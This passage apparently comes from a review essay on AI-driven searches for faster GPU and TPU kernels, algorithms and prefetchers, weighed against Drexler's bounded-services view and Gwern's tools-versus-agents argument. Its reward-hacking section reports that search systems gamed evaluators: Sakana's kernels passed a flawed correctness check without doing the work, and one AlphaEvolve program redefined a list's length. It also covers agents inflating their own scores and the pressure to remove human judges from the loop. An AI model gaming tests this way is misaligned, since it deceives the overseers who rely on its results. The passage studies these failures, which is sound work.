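One of the production kernels slides filters along a record of a user's past actions. After a search of 300 steps, it was 2.30 times as fast on an NVIDIA H100 as the standard PyTorch function for this job. But many engineers already use a workaround that reshapes the data so a better-optimized function can process it, and the new kernel was only 1.62 times as fast as the workaround. On a much larger input that the search had not targeted, the kernel ran at half the workaround's speed. Meta's system falls back on the standard function in such cases.

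For Meta, having a kernel at all can matter more than having a fast one. If its MTIA chips lack a kernel for even one step in preparing the data, separate servers may have to do that work. For one production model, 99 percent of requests finished within 97 milliseconds when separate servers were used, compared with 61 milliseconds when they weren't.

### A stronger PyTorch baseline

SOL-ExecBench tests kernels against better code. Lin and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, took 235 problems from 124 AI models and had agents speed up the PyTorch code for each one. The agents could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, and their fastest valid version became the baseline. The benchmark then scores a new kernel by how close it comes to the "speed of light", the shortest time the hardware allows:

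score = (T_b − T_s) / ((T_k − T_s) + (T_b − T_s))

Here T_k is the kernel's running time, T_b is the baseline's and T_s is the hardware limit. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 50 / (25 + 50) = 0.67. The baseline scores 0.5, and a kernel that reaches the hardware limit scores 1.

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reported the top results on three of the benchmark's four parts. The system, built at Amazon, keeps an archive of every correct kernel for each problem. A language model acts as the controller, picking a kernel from the archive and suggesting a change. Other agents write the new version, compile it and time it on a B200. More than a thousand agents worked at once, all using Claude Opus 5.5.

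On the 209 problems in those three parts, the kernels averaged 4.40 times the baseline's speed. The average was 9.19 times for kernels that use low-precision numbers, where the baseline leaves the most room for improvement, and about 4 times for the rest. Two kernels were slower than the baseline. The average score on single operations was 0.82, and a kernel with that score closes about 78 percent of the gap between the baseline and the hardware limit.

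The same kernels were about 11 times as fast as code from PyTorch's standard compiler. Most of the difference comes from the baseline, since the compiler's code takes about 2.1 times as long to run as the benchmark's. The rest is because Amazon's GPUs ran at a higher clock speed than the benchmark's official machines.

Keeping slow kernels in the archive sometimes led to faster ones. In one problem, a kernel ran at 9.71 times the baseline's speed, and the controller proposed a new design for its attention part. The first attempt at this design ran at only 1.52 times the baseline's speed, so a search that kept only improvements would have dropped it. Later agents repaired the design and combined it with other work, and the best descendant reached 27.36 times. The benefit was modest, because the best kernel without that ancestor reached 24.87 times.

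### Production kernels on TPUs

Google's TPU programmers usually rely on XLA, a compiler that turns ordinary code into kernels. For the most important operations, experts write faster kernels by hand. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai et al., 2026) compares a Google system with both kinds of kernel on a TPU v6e. In each round, Gemini 3.1 Pro plans a change and writes the code. The system then tests the kernel, tunes its tile sizes and records where the kernel spends its time, which informs the next plan.

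Feedback greatly increased the number of tasks solved. When Gemini wrote 100 kernels for each of JAXBench's 50 tasks without seeing any results, it produced a correct one for only 10 tasks. MaxKernel solved all 50 with five separate runs of five rounds each. Its kernels averaged 1.62 times XLA's speed, counting any slower than XLA as a tie, and were faster than XLA on 34 tasks.

Eight of the tasks also have kernels that experts tuned by hand. The table gives both sets of speeds relative to XLA.

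| Operation | Hand-tuned | MaxKernel |
|---|---|---|
| Flash attention | 2.47 | 2.37 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 4.26 | 3.87 |
| Sparse attention | 2.45 | 5.03 |
| Paged attention | 2.41 | 6.74 |
| Ragged paged attention | 4.65 | 1.42 |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Grouped matrix multiplication | 1.69 | 2.39 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.69 |

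MaxKernel's kernels were about 11 percent faster than the experts' on average, but with so few tasks, one kernel can change the result. They would be 3 percent slower on average if paged attention were excluded, and a third faster if ragged paged attention, which handles texts of different lengths together, were excluded instead. The search had no access to the experts' code.

### The best expert attention kernels

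In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) had an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 try to write better attention kernels for the B200 GPU than those in cuDNN, NVIDIA's closed-source library, and FlashAttention-4, whose code is public. NVIDIA's engineers and FlashAttention's developers had each spent months optimizing theirs. The agent could read hardware manuals, its own earlier kernels and FlashAttention-4's code, and it decided what to try and when to test it. When it got stuck, a supervising program reviewed its progress and suggested new directions.

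In seven days, the agent tried more than 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions. The main test covered four text lengths, with and without a causal mask, which lets each token use only earlier tokens. With the mask, the final kernel was 0.4 to 3.5 percent faster than cuDNN and 5.0 to 10.5 percent faster than FlashAttention-4. Without the mask, it was about 2 percent faster than cuDNN on long texts, but the differences on short texts were within the measurement error.

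The most valuable change that Chen, Ye and colleagues analyzed was to the rescaling step in FlashAttention. An earlier version of the agent's kernel checked whether a larger score had appeared and skipped the rescaling if not. This saved arithmetic, but the check forced groups of threads to wait for one another. The agent removed the check, so the kernel always computes a scaling factor and uses 1 when nothing has changed. That made attention without a mask 8.1 percent faster. Another change gave a 2.1 percent speedup by assigning more registers, the chip's fastest storage, to a group of threads that had been running out of them.

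Chen, Ye and colleagues also tested the kernel on 80 combinations of text length, batch size and mask, most of which the search had not used, because tuning it to eight settings could have made it worse in others. The kernel beat FlashAttention-4 in 74 of them, with an average gain of 3 percent across all 80, and cuDNN in 68, with an average gain of 10 percent. The agent then adapted the kernel in 30 minutes to grouped-query attention, a common variant in which several queries share the same keys and values.

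By October, a much simpler approach could beat many expert kernels, though not the best attention kernels. In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave a general coding agent, mostly running Claude Fable 5.1, a short prompt asking for a correct kernel at least 1.2 times as fast as the existing one. They supplied no manuals, testing software or search procedure, and told the agent not to look at the existing code. On a B200, the agent's kernels beat the best open-source library on 8 of 10 operations, by average factors of 1.14 to 2.34. On the operation that FlashAttention-4 was built for, the agent's kernel ran at only 0.77 times the library's speed, while AVO's kernel ran at 1.18 times in the same tests.

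Chen, Peng and colleagues also gave the same model their reconstruction of a specialized kernel-writing framework. On tasks with a single input shape, the kernels produced with the framework ran at 0.95 times the speed of those from the short prompt. The framework still helped when one solution had to handle every shape an operation might receive.

Production kernels have to handle many shapes, and *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) warns that speedups measured on only a few shapes tend to shrink in real use. Its system, KernelSeek, wrote an attention kernel for Hopper, the NVIDIA chip generation before the B200. The kernel beat cuDNN in 111 of 145 scenarios. Several of the decisive gains came from outside the main calculation. For example, removing an unnecessary copying step saved about 38 microseconds each time a program used the kernel.

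### Comparing the speedups

The table lists the main results, starting with the easiest baselines.

| System | Hardware | Tasks | Baseline | Speed relative to baseline | Search effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelEvolve | NVIDIA, AMD, MTIA | About 10 in production | PyTorch | 1.25–17 | 300 steps for one kernel |
| CompoundingKernel | B200 | 209 | PyTorch code improved by agents | 4.40 on average | Over 1,000 agents at once |
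| MaxKernel | TPU v6e | 50 | XLA compiler | 1.62 on average | 25 rounds per task |
| MaxKernel | TPU v6e | 8 | Hand-tuned kernels | 1.11 on average | 25 rounds per task |
| AlphaEvolve | TPU | 1 kernel, many shapes | Engineers' tiling rule | 1.23 on average | Days |
| JustGoal | B200 | 10 | Best open-source libraries | 0.77–2.34 | One session per input shape |
| AVO | B200 | 8 settings of one kernel | FlashAttention-4 | Up to 1.105 | 7 days |
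| AVO | B200 | 8 settings of one kernel | cuDNN | Up to 1.035 | 7 days |

The largest possible speedup depends on how much time the baseline wastes. On most SOL-ExecBench problems, a perfect kernel would be about ten times as fast as the baseline. According to *AutoKernel*, FlashAttention-3 reached 85 percent of the H100's theoretical peak, so no kernel doing the same arithmetic on that chip could be more than about 1.18 times as fast (1 / 0.85).

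A 10 percent speedup over an expert kernel can be as impressive an engineering result as a 4.4-fold speedup over a slow one. Suppose the hardware limit for each of two operations is 100 microseconds. If the slow kernel takes 1,000 microseconds, a 4.4-fold speedup cuts this to 227, which removes 86 percent of the time above that limit. If the expert kernel takes 118, a 10 percent speedup cuts this to 107, which removes about 60 percent of the excess that specialists had failed to reduce in months of work.

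How useful a gain is depends on the baseline. A 4.4-fold gain saves that much computing only if somebody is running the slow baseline. Qu and colleagues expect smaller gains when they put their kernels into software that serves language models, because that software already uses well-tuned libraries. A gain of a few percent over cuDNN would save time even for people who already use the best available kernel.

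Comparisons between search systems are harder to interpret, because a system can beat its rivals by a wide margin and still be slower than existing code. *K-Search* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reported kernels that were on average 2.10 times as fast as those from OpenEvolve, the free version of AlphaEvolve. Given the same time on an H100, AVO then beat K-Search by about 31 percent on three tasks. But on one of those tasks, AVO's kernel was faster than the expert-written reference for only 10.5 percent of the inputs.

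### Measurement as the bottleneck

Qu and colleagues found that their agents were already waiting for GPUs, so adding more agents was unlikely to speed up the search. Early in the Amazon run, about five requests were in line for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only about 13 percent of the time. Each agent reserved a GPU for its entire test, including the compiling, which a CPU can do, and the 12 to 15 seconds it took a command line to start.

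The engineers moved compiling out of the reserved period, cut start-up time to milliseconds and made a few other changes. With the same number of GPUs and agent slots, the system evaluated 3.6 times as many kernels per hour. Adding agents to the old setup would probably only have lengthened the queues.

A separate experiment also suggests that testing faster helps more than choosing kernels more cleverly. Qu and colleagues compared their controller with a fixed formula for choosing which kernel to improve, giving each 24 hours per problem. The controller found the faster kernel on 35 of 38 problems, but it also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. When the number of attempts was equal, it won on only 15. Requiring agents to read reference material about kernels made no measurable difference.

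Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limits this kind of search. Their evidence is good for their own system, but they made several changes at once and have not tested the claim directly by varying the number of agents. Returns also fell quickly, with the first 2 percent of the kernels evaluated producing 81 percent of the total improvement in score. Most of the later measurements therefore went toward small gains, though these gains decided many leaderboard places.

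## What people supply, and how scores mislead

Faster measurement helps a search only if the scores reflect what people want. Choosing what to measure is still mostly a human job, as Drexler expected in 2019. But language models have taken over much of the work of defining search spaces, which he expected people to keep doing.

### The division of labor

The table shows how people and software divided the work in three kinds of system.

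| System | What people supplied | What the search chose |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet, DARTS | The allowed operations, the way cells stack, the training recipe | The operations in a cell and the connections between them |
| AlphaTensor | The cube that represents the problem, the legal moves, the score, 5 million solved examples | The sequence of moves |
| AlphaEvolve | A working program, the blocks open to change, the evaluator, background knowledge | The code in those blocks |

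The human choices limited what the earlier searches could find. DARTS could not have found an attention layer, because its list of operations didn't include one. Fawzi and colleagues restricted AlphaTensor's coefficients to whole numbers from −2 to 2, which excluded the complex coefficients in AlphaEvolve's method with 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve can write any code inside the marked blocks, so its users define the search space mainly by choosing which blocks to mark.

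People still have to write the starting program and the evaluator. In Google's tutorial for AlphaEvolve, the starting program for packing 26 circles just arranges most of the circles in two rings. When the evaluator rejects a program, it sends the language model an explanation.

Harder problems take more preparation. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) worked on a kind of encryption that lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it. They supplied code that experts had already optimized, descriptions of the encryption method and the chip, and a list of optimization strategies to try. In 24 hours, using 100 TPUs, the search made one key operation 2.5 times as fast. That is a large gain over expert code, but experts had also suggested which optimizations to try.

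Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, applied evolutionary code search to 11 problems in computer systems, such as scheduling jobs in the cloud. Each search took between 40 minutes and 12 hours and cost at most $20. People spent a few hours to a few days preparing the prompt, evaluator and test setup, so the preparation often took longer than the search.

Better starting material did not always help. One task was to schedule jobs on cheap cloud machines that can become unavailable at any moment. The search did better starting from a simple rule than from the best published one, which left it less room to explore. In another task, ordering database transactions, a hint about processing them in batches led to worse designs than no hint.

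Cheng, Liu and colleagues also surveyed 31 PhD students about how they spend their research time. Designing and evaluating algorithms, the two steps this kind of search automates, took up about 42 percent of that time. Even if software did both instantly, research would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

### Finding a score that works

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 outside mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. Google's experts had already spent many months learning how to state problems in a form that led to valid solutions. For the problem of touching balls, for example, they found that evolving programs to search for an arrangement worked better than asking for one directly. Google DeepMind put what they had learned into the instructions for an AI assistant, which then drafted starting programs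 and evaluators for the outside mathematicians.

Even with this help, the mathematicians usually ran more than one experiment per problem, starting with short runs and changing the score after looking at the results. One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts in many dimensions) as possible. A score that counted only complete solutions could not guide the search, because an arrangement that missed one edge scored the same as one that missed half of them.

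The mathematician asked about partial scores. An arrangement that slices 99 percent of the edges may look nothing like one that slices them all, so partial credit could lead the search the wrong way. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search try incomplete arrangements but still favor complete ones.

Several of the mathematicians published papers on what they found. They had no limits on computing costs and could ask the AlphaEvolve team for help, so other users may find the process harder.

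Combining two goals in one number also requires judgment. Cheng, Liu and colleagues looked for a fast way to reorder a table so that a language model reading it can reuse more of its earlier computation. Their score was

score = 0.5 × h + 0.5 / (1 + t)

where h is the share of the text that the model can reuse and t is the time the reordering takes. Suppose program A reaches 70 percent reuse in 2 seconds, and program B reaches 60 percent in 1 second. With t in seconds, B wins by 0.55 to 0.52. With t in minutes, A wins by 0.83 to 0.79. Nothing about the programs has changed, but the search would now develop a different one.

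The formula did no visible harm here, since the winning program matched the published method's reuse and ran at least three times as fast. For another problem whose score also combined quality with running time, the researchers said they struggled to decide how to weight the two.

### How a search exploits a faulty test

Reward hacking occurs when a program gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. It can happen without any intent to cheat. Suppose one candidate in a thousand happens to trigger a flaw that gives it an enormous score. A search that tries 1,000 candidates has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one such program, and a search that tries 5,000 has a 99 percent chance. The search then keeps the faulty program because of its score and bases new ones on it.

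The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. Sakana used language models to evolve kernels and reported that the kernels often ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations.

Outsiders who reran the published kernels soon found problems. One that Sakana had listed as about 150 times as fast as PyTorch was actually about three times slower. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, asked the company's o3-mini model what was wrong with the code, and it found the bug in 11 seconds. Beyer also pointed out warning signs in Sakana's own results, since its two rounds of timing differed wildly and code that simple had no chance of beating NVIDIA's heavily optimized libraries.

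Sakana acknowledged the mistake within days. A memory-handling flaw in the evaluation code had let some kernels pass the correctness check without doing the required work, and the search had also found loopholes in some of the benchmark's tasks. The company apologized, tightened its tests and said it would revise the paper. It later published robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions.

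AlphaEvolve's users had similar trouble. One reported that the system had invented a new kind of list and changed the meaning of its length. AlphaEvolve could not edit the evaluators in this study either, but a program can still get an undeserved score through the answers it returns. Keeping the evaluator out of the search's reach therefore does not always stop the search from gaming the score, although Google's tutorial says it does.

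### A proxy that ranked designs wrongly

A quick test can mislead a search even when no program exploits it. In *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy*, Kon, Jain and colleagues (2026) had coding agents design prefetchers, the parts of a processor that predict which data will be needed next and fetch it early. Fully testing one design in simulation takes more than a day. An intermediate test, with fewer workloads and shorter simulations, takes two to four hours.

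The agents also built their own quick tests, which used even fewer workloads. The table shows how often these tests ranked two designs in the same order as the intermediate test, counting only pairs that differed by at least 0.1 percent.

| Workloads in the quick test | Speed relative to the intermediate test | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 3 times | 86% |
| 16–20 | 26 times | 77% |
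| 7–15 | 65 times | 57% |
| 6 or fewer | 59 times | 50% |

The smallest tests did no better than chance. In a separate check of eight prefetchers from a design competition, running shorter simulations of every workload kept 26 of the 28 pairs in the right order. Instead running fewer workloads put seven pairs in the wrong order and changed the winner.

These errors did limited damage because the quick tests were used only to choose which designs went on to the intermediate test. Of the 69 improvements that the quick tests predicted, 60 also appeared in the intermediate test. That figure doesn't account for good designs that were rejected because of the quick tests, and losing those may be the greater harm from a poor proxy.

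### Checks and their limits

Hidden test inputs can reveal whether a program has only adapted to the visible ones. The best prefetcher made a simulated four-core processor 14.0 percent faster on the 14 combinations of workloads used in the search and 12.0 percent faster on 469 others, so most of the gain carried over. But hidden inputs usually come from the same source as the visible ones and may miss the same rare cases. They also become less useful if the search repeatedly receives its scores on them, so Kon and colleagues removed the full test's results from the agents' prompts.

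Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, argue that a search should not have access to the evaluator's code either. They report that EvoX and two other systems direct their components to read it, and that letting an agent help judge its own work inflated its scores. They are promoting a rival system, but the advice is sensible, since it is easy to fit a program to known test cases.

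Measuring the winner again corrects for luck, a subtler source of error. Suppose 1,000 kernels are equally fast and each timing has a random error of about 2 percent. The kernel with the luckiest timing will look about 6 percent faster than it is. A fresh measurement removes this advantage, but it can't correct a fault in the timing method.

A formal equivalence check would prove that a new program always gives the same output as the old one, without relying on test inputs. Gorantala and colleagues call automatic checking of this kind an unsolved research problem for their encryption code, and their largest single speedup shows one of the difficulties. AlphaEvolve removed a step that converted certain numbers to 8-bit integers. This was safe because the numbers were always between 0 and 255, and their existing format, bf16, represents whole numbers exactly up to 256 but cannot represent 257.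 The two programs are therefore interchangeable only for the numbers that this encryption scheme produces, and a checker would have to take that range into account.

For now, an engineer reviews the winning code before it goes into the encryption library. Review works well for code like AlphaEvolve's one-line scheduling rule for Google's data centers. It is much harder for the programs in the mathematicians' experiments, which often ran to more than a thousand lines. The mathematicians mostly judged these programs by looking at pictures of the results and the objects they had produced.

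Bäuerle and colleagues also used an AI critic to check each experiment for known kinds of reward hacking before it started. Users found it helpful, but new hacks still appeared often during the runs.

### Problems with trustworthy evaluators

*Barbarians at the Gate* argues that many problems in computer systems suit automated search because researchers can run a proposed solution and measure its performance. The best candidates involve a small, separate piece of code, a test that takes little time and compute, and a clear way to tell whether an answer is correct. A load balancer, which spreads requests over many machines, has all three. Researchers can measure how evenly it spreads the work, and its answer is correct as long as every request reaches a copy of the right service.

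Changing the steps a database follows to answer a query is riskier, because no program can decide in every case whether two arbitrary sets of steps always give the same result. Some changes, such as reordering the joins between tables, are provably safe. Protocols that keep many computers in agreement are also a poor fit, because their code is spread across a large system and its parts interact in complicated ways.

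Tests that need a lot of time and computation also limit what a search can do. One of the 11 problems, compressing a neural network's weights, required GPUs and took 12 hours. The result used about as many bits as the baseline, but its perplexity was 14.2 percent worse.

Even a good candidate may depend on a crude simulator. The simulator for ordering database transactions assumes every operation takes the same time, so gains measured in it may not carry over to a real database. The choice of test data also matters. When Cheng, Liu and colleagues evolved a rule for scheduling cloud jobs using only one pattern of machine availability, it did worse on other patterns. In their main experiment, they guided the search with a random 30 percent of their recordings, and the resulting rule saved 7 percent more on average than the best published one. They measured this on all the recordings, including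 those that guided the search, so the gain on new data may be somewhat smaller.

### Automating the human part

Some newer systems automate part of what people supply. EvoX, for example, evolves its search strategy, although people still supply the problem, the evaluator and the budget. Liu and colleagues report that EvoX scored 30.52 on a problem of placing AI models on GPUs, compared with 26.26 for the best earlier AI system and 21.89 for the best human solution. Their reported gain in circle packing is doubtful. They list EvoX at 2.636 and AlphaEvolve at 2.635, but AlphaEvolve's total was 2.6358, which also rounds to 2.636.

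Other systems change the evaluator. *Janus* (2026) evolves programs alongside proxies that are easier to run than the real tests, and keeps correcting the proxies with a limited number of real tests. It needed 59 percent fewer real tests to match the final improvement of a similar system that evolved only programs. *SIRIS* (2026) mentions a database project that evolves its simulator together with the rules it is testing. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* has language models propose new goals and turn them into scores, because a scientist's original goal may be an imperfect proxy.

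DuoDiscover, a framework from October 2026, searches for both better designs and efficient ways to test them. Kon and colleagues built their prefetcher system, DuoArchitect, on it. Its agents, which run on Claude Opus 5.5, also look for the bottleneck most worth addressing before they write a design.

In one case, an agent altered its private copy of the simulator to test what would happen if memory-address lookups took no time. Some workloads ran 7 to 19 percent faster, so the lookups were a bottleneck. The processor keeps the tables for these lookups in its caches, small fast memories arranged in levels. Another experiment showed that keeping the tables in the second-level cache would recover 2 to 8 percent, but keeping them in the larger shared cache would gain almost nothing. The agent then designed a way to keep them in the second-level cache, which made the processor 1.24 percent faster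 in the intermediate test.

Over about 13 days, the agents put roughly 19,800 designs through quick tests, 1,521 through the intermediate test and 22 through the full test. A full test uses about 3,000 core-hours (one processor core working for an hour), so fully testing every design would have taken around 59 million core-hours. The intermediate tests used at most 133,000 in total. The best design made the simulated processor 9.2 percent faster than the baseline, compared with 3.5 percent for the human winner of the competition and 3.9 percent for an earlier AI system.

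Before this search began, people chose the starting design, the storage each prefetcher could use, the workloads for the search and the ones to hold back, and a template for the quick tests. They also wrote the checks that reject illegal designs. During the search, the agents could change the weight given to each of three measures of speed, but they could not change the final test.

People also chose to run the search on a simulated processor with half the usual second-level and shared cache. This may have been one of the most valuable decisions, because small caches expose wasteful prefetching that larger ones would hide. The design from that search did best even on the full-size processor, where designs from two other searches, which halved only the shared cache, gained 7.1 and 8.0 percent. With only three runs, chance may explain part of the difference.

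## Whether these systems are bounded services

Even in the prefetcher search, people set the task and controlled the final test, as the client of a service does in Drexler's description. The table shows whether the main kinds of system meet this condition and his others. The last row covers a coding agent that rewrites its own code, introduced in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

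| System | Who set the task | Size of the search | Product | Does the product contain the searcher? | Does it help build AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet, DARTS | Researchers | 2,000 and 5 GPU-days | Image classifier | No | Little |
| VeLO, Lion | Researchers | 4,000 TPU-months and 3,000 TPU-days | Optimizer | No | Yes |
| AlphaTensor, AlphaDev | Researchers | A week and up to two days | Short algorithm | No | Slightly |
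| AlphaChip | Chip engineers | 48 hours of pre-training, then hours per block | Chip layout | No | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve | Its user | Days for the Gemini kernel | Program | No | Sometimes |
| AVO | Engineers | Seven days | GPU kernel | No | Yes |
| autoresearch | Its user | Five minutes per experiment | Training program | No | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Researchers | 80 new agents in about two weeks | Coding agent | Yes | Possibly |

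Most of these systems are easy to classify as bounded because their outputs cannot do the design work that produced them. AlphaDev's sorting routine cannot write another routine, and a NASNet classifier cannot design a network. The searches all had limits too, but a bounded search can still be very large. VeLO used about 24,000 times as many chip-days as DARTS.

AlphaEvolve has also become a commercial service. In December 2025 Google offered it to cloud customers through an early access program (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*). Customers supply the evaluator and starting program, as AlphaEvolve's users always have, and Google restricts the offer to problems that customers can define in code and measure objectively.

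The line between tool and product is less clear when the product is used to improve the tool. AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini to write programs, sped up a kernel used to train Gemini. Engineers decided to use the kernel and no program altered itself, so this is recursive technology improvement as Drexler described it. An earlier experiment came closer to self-modification. According to Zhang and colleagues, Metz and colleagues built a neural-network optimizer in 2021 that took part in its own training.

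### Gwern's argument for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay he later expanded, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems that choose their own actions will outperform passive ones, even at purely intellectual work. He saw early architecture search as evidence of this trend.

He was answering a proposal that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made in 2011. In Karnofsky's sense, a tool calculates which action would score best on some measure and shows the answer to a person. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought that powerful AI could be extremely useful as a tool, and much safer than as an agent.

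Gwern's economic objection was that people are slow. If human approval takes half the time needed to make a decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the pace. Companies that remove human approval will therefore have an advantage over those that don't.

His other objection was that agents learn better. Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a material melts, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If it receives measurements at random temperatures, it will need roughly a thousand. If it can choose each temperature, it can halve the remaining range with each measurement and finish in about ten.

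Gwern found the same advantage at every level of a neural network. A program can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to learn from, and how large a step to take in training. It can also choose its own hyperparameters and architecture. He cited dozens of papers on this, including the one by Zoph and Le, and expected networks designed by reinforcement-learning agents to do better than those designed by hand.

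He added a short proof that agents can never be worse than tools. An agent that only answers questions is a tool, so an agent can match any tool if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

### Choosing actions within a bounded task

Little of this contradicts Drexler, because he counted agents as one class of product that can provide services. He also thought that optimizing a system for a bounded task was itself a bounded task. Zoph and Le's controller made many choices for every network, but it made each one from a short list of options. Its objective did not extend beyond the networks it designed.

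Gwern envisioned architecture search becoming something close to a service. A customer would upload a dataset and a formula for scoring errors, and a network running on a large GPU cluster would design and train a suitable model. Google's Cloud AutoML was a simple version of this. In Gwern's version, the designing network would also learn from thousands of earlier customers' tasks, so it would keep improving between jobs even though each job was limited.

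The proof does not account for the difference between limits imposed on an agent and limits it chooses to respect. By the same reasoning, an agent with no limits could match any limited agent by choosing to respect the limits, but its user would be relying on that choice. Someone who values the limits therefore has a reason to prefer the restricted system even if it scores slightly worse.

The early architecture searches turned out to be weaker evidence than Gwern supposed, because hand-designed networks and even random search remained competitive with them. Gwern quotes François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, who suspected in January 2019 that within ten years automated search would entirely replace the training and architecture tricks of 2015 to 2019. Almost eight years later, the transformer and AdamW, both from that period, are still in wide use.

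Newer systems support Gwern's view better. Feedback from tests greatly increased the number of TPU kernels that Gemini got right, and agents that could rewrite a training program beat TPE in Auto-Research Arena, although they also had more options. Choosing experiments based on earlier results clearly helps. In both cases, though, the agents worked toward a score people had defined, and the product was an ordinary program.

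The argument about speed is harder to answer. People often spend longer preparing an evolutionary code search than the search takes to run, so the obvious way to go faster is to automate the preparation too. Some systems already propose their own goals or revise their own evaluators.

Drexler argued that people could set goals and judge results from outside the research loop without slowing it down. This works as long as they can judge quickly. If judging becomes the slowest step, competition will put pressure on companies to hand it to AI systems as well, and the human client could be the first part of the arrangement they remove.

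### General models take over the search

Drexler did not foresee what kind of AI would do the searching. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, as he acknowledged by 2023, but a single language model could translate, answer medical questions and write code. By then he also thought that general agents looked easier to achieve than before and that people would probably build them. One of his arguments against such agents had been that packing so many abilities into one system would be too complicated. He conceded that language models had seriously weakened this argument, but he did not give it up entirely.

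*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Drexler's 2019 report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS), his name for a set of services that together cover every task. It faults the report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. After reading the report, the post's author had pictured developers training a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, starting with the cheapest, but allows that Drexler may not have meant this.

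Automated search itself made the change the post describes, from networks trained for one kind of problem, as in AlphaTensor, to general language models, as in AlphaEvolve.

In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, from June 2025, Drexler wrote that in 2019 he "had no idea of the potential strength and generality of LLMs". He still expected specialization, with large general models directing many smaller ones, because the computation needed for training grows roughly with the square of a model's size. Larger models need both more training data and more computation per token. The computation needed to train one model with 500 billion parameters could train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each.

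The kernel-writing systems don't yet look like this. Amazon's CompoundingKernel gave more than a thousand agents different roles, but the same general model filled all of them.

Drexler's later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* points to AutoML, architecture search and kernel-writing tools as signs that recursive improvement has begun. In his account, many tools remove friction from research, and people increasingly combine them into automated workflows. He treats coordinating the tools as one more task, so "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool".

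That is a fair defense of his account of progress. Matrix methods, kernels and training programs still have separate evaluators and products, even when the same model works on all of them. It is a weaker defense of his account of safety. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that AI systems are unlikely to conspire if people assemble them from diverse competitors, critics and monitors with opposing roles. A thousand copies of one model offer much less of that diversity, because they may share blind spots.

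### From a fixed pipeline to an agent

Language models have also gained control over the search itself. Chen and colleagues, who developed AVO, describe the change with two formulas. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, each new program comes from

new program = Generate(Sample(P))

where P is the collection of earlier programs and their scores. Fixed rules decide which earlier programs the language model sees, when to test the new one and whether to keep it. In AVO, the formula becomes

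new program = Agent(P, K, f)

K is a library of reference material and f is the scoring function. The agent now does the sampling and testing itself, so it can diagnose why an unfinished kernel failed and fix it before submitting anything. It can also run commands and navigate files.

People still supplied K and the scoring function f. The function gave any incorrect kernel a zero, however fast it was, and the system saved a new version only if it was correct and at least as fast as the best so far. AVO therefore did the same kind of job as the older systems. The engineers asked for a faster kernel and got one after seven days, and the kernel itself contained no agent.

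FunSearch's design limited its language model to returning text, which the surrounding program then tested. The text was code, so engineers still had to run it somewhere safe, but the model had no other way to act. An agent that can run commands has many more options, and it stays within its task only if its permissions prevent it from leaving or it follows its instructions.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

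Unlike Chen and colleagues' agent, which worked on kernels, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) modifies its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would be beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most useful changes, so Zhang and colleagues designed the DGM to use tests instead.

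The DGM starts with one simple coding agent, a Python program built around a language model. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those with high scores and few children. The parent examines records of its own performance on programming tasks, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its own code to create a new agent.

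The new agent first tries 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to more tasks and joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The eventual winner on one benchmark had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, to make the changes. One search used SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks in real Python projects, and another used Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. They also tested the winners from each search on the other benchmark and with other language models.

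| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same model as in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

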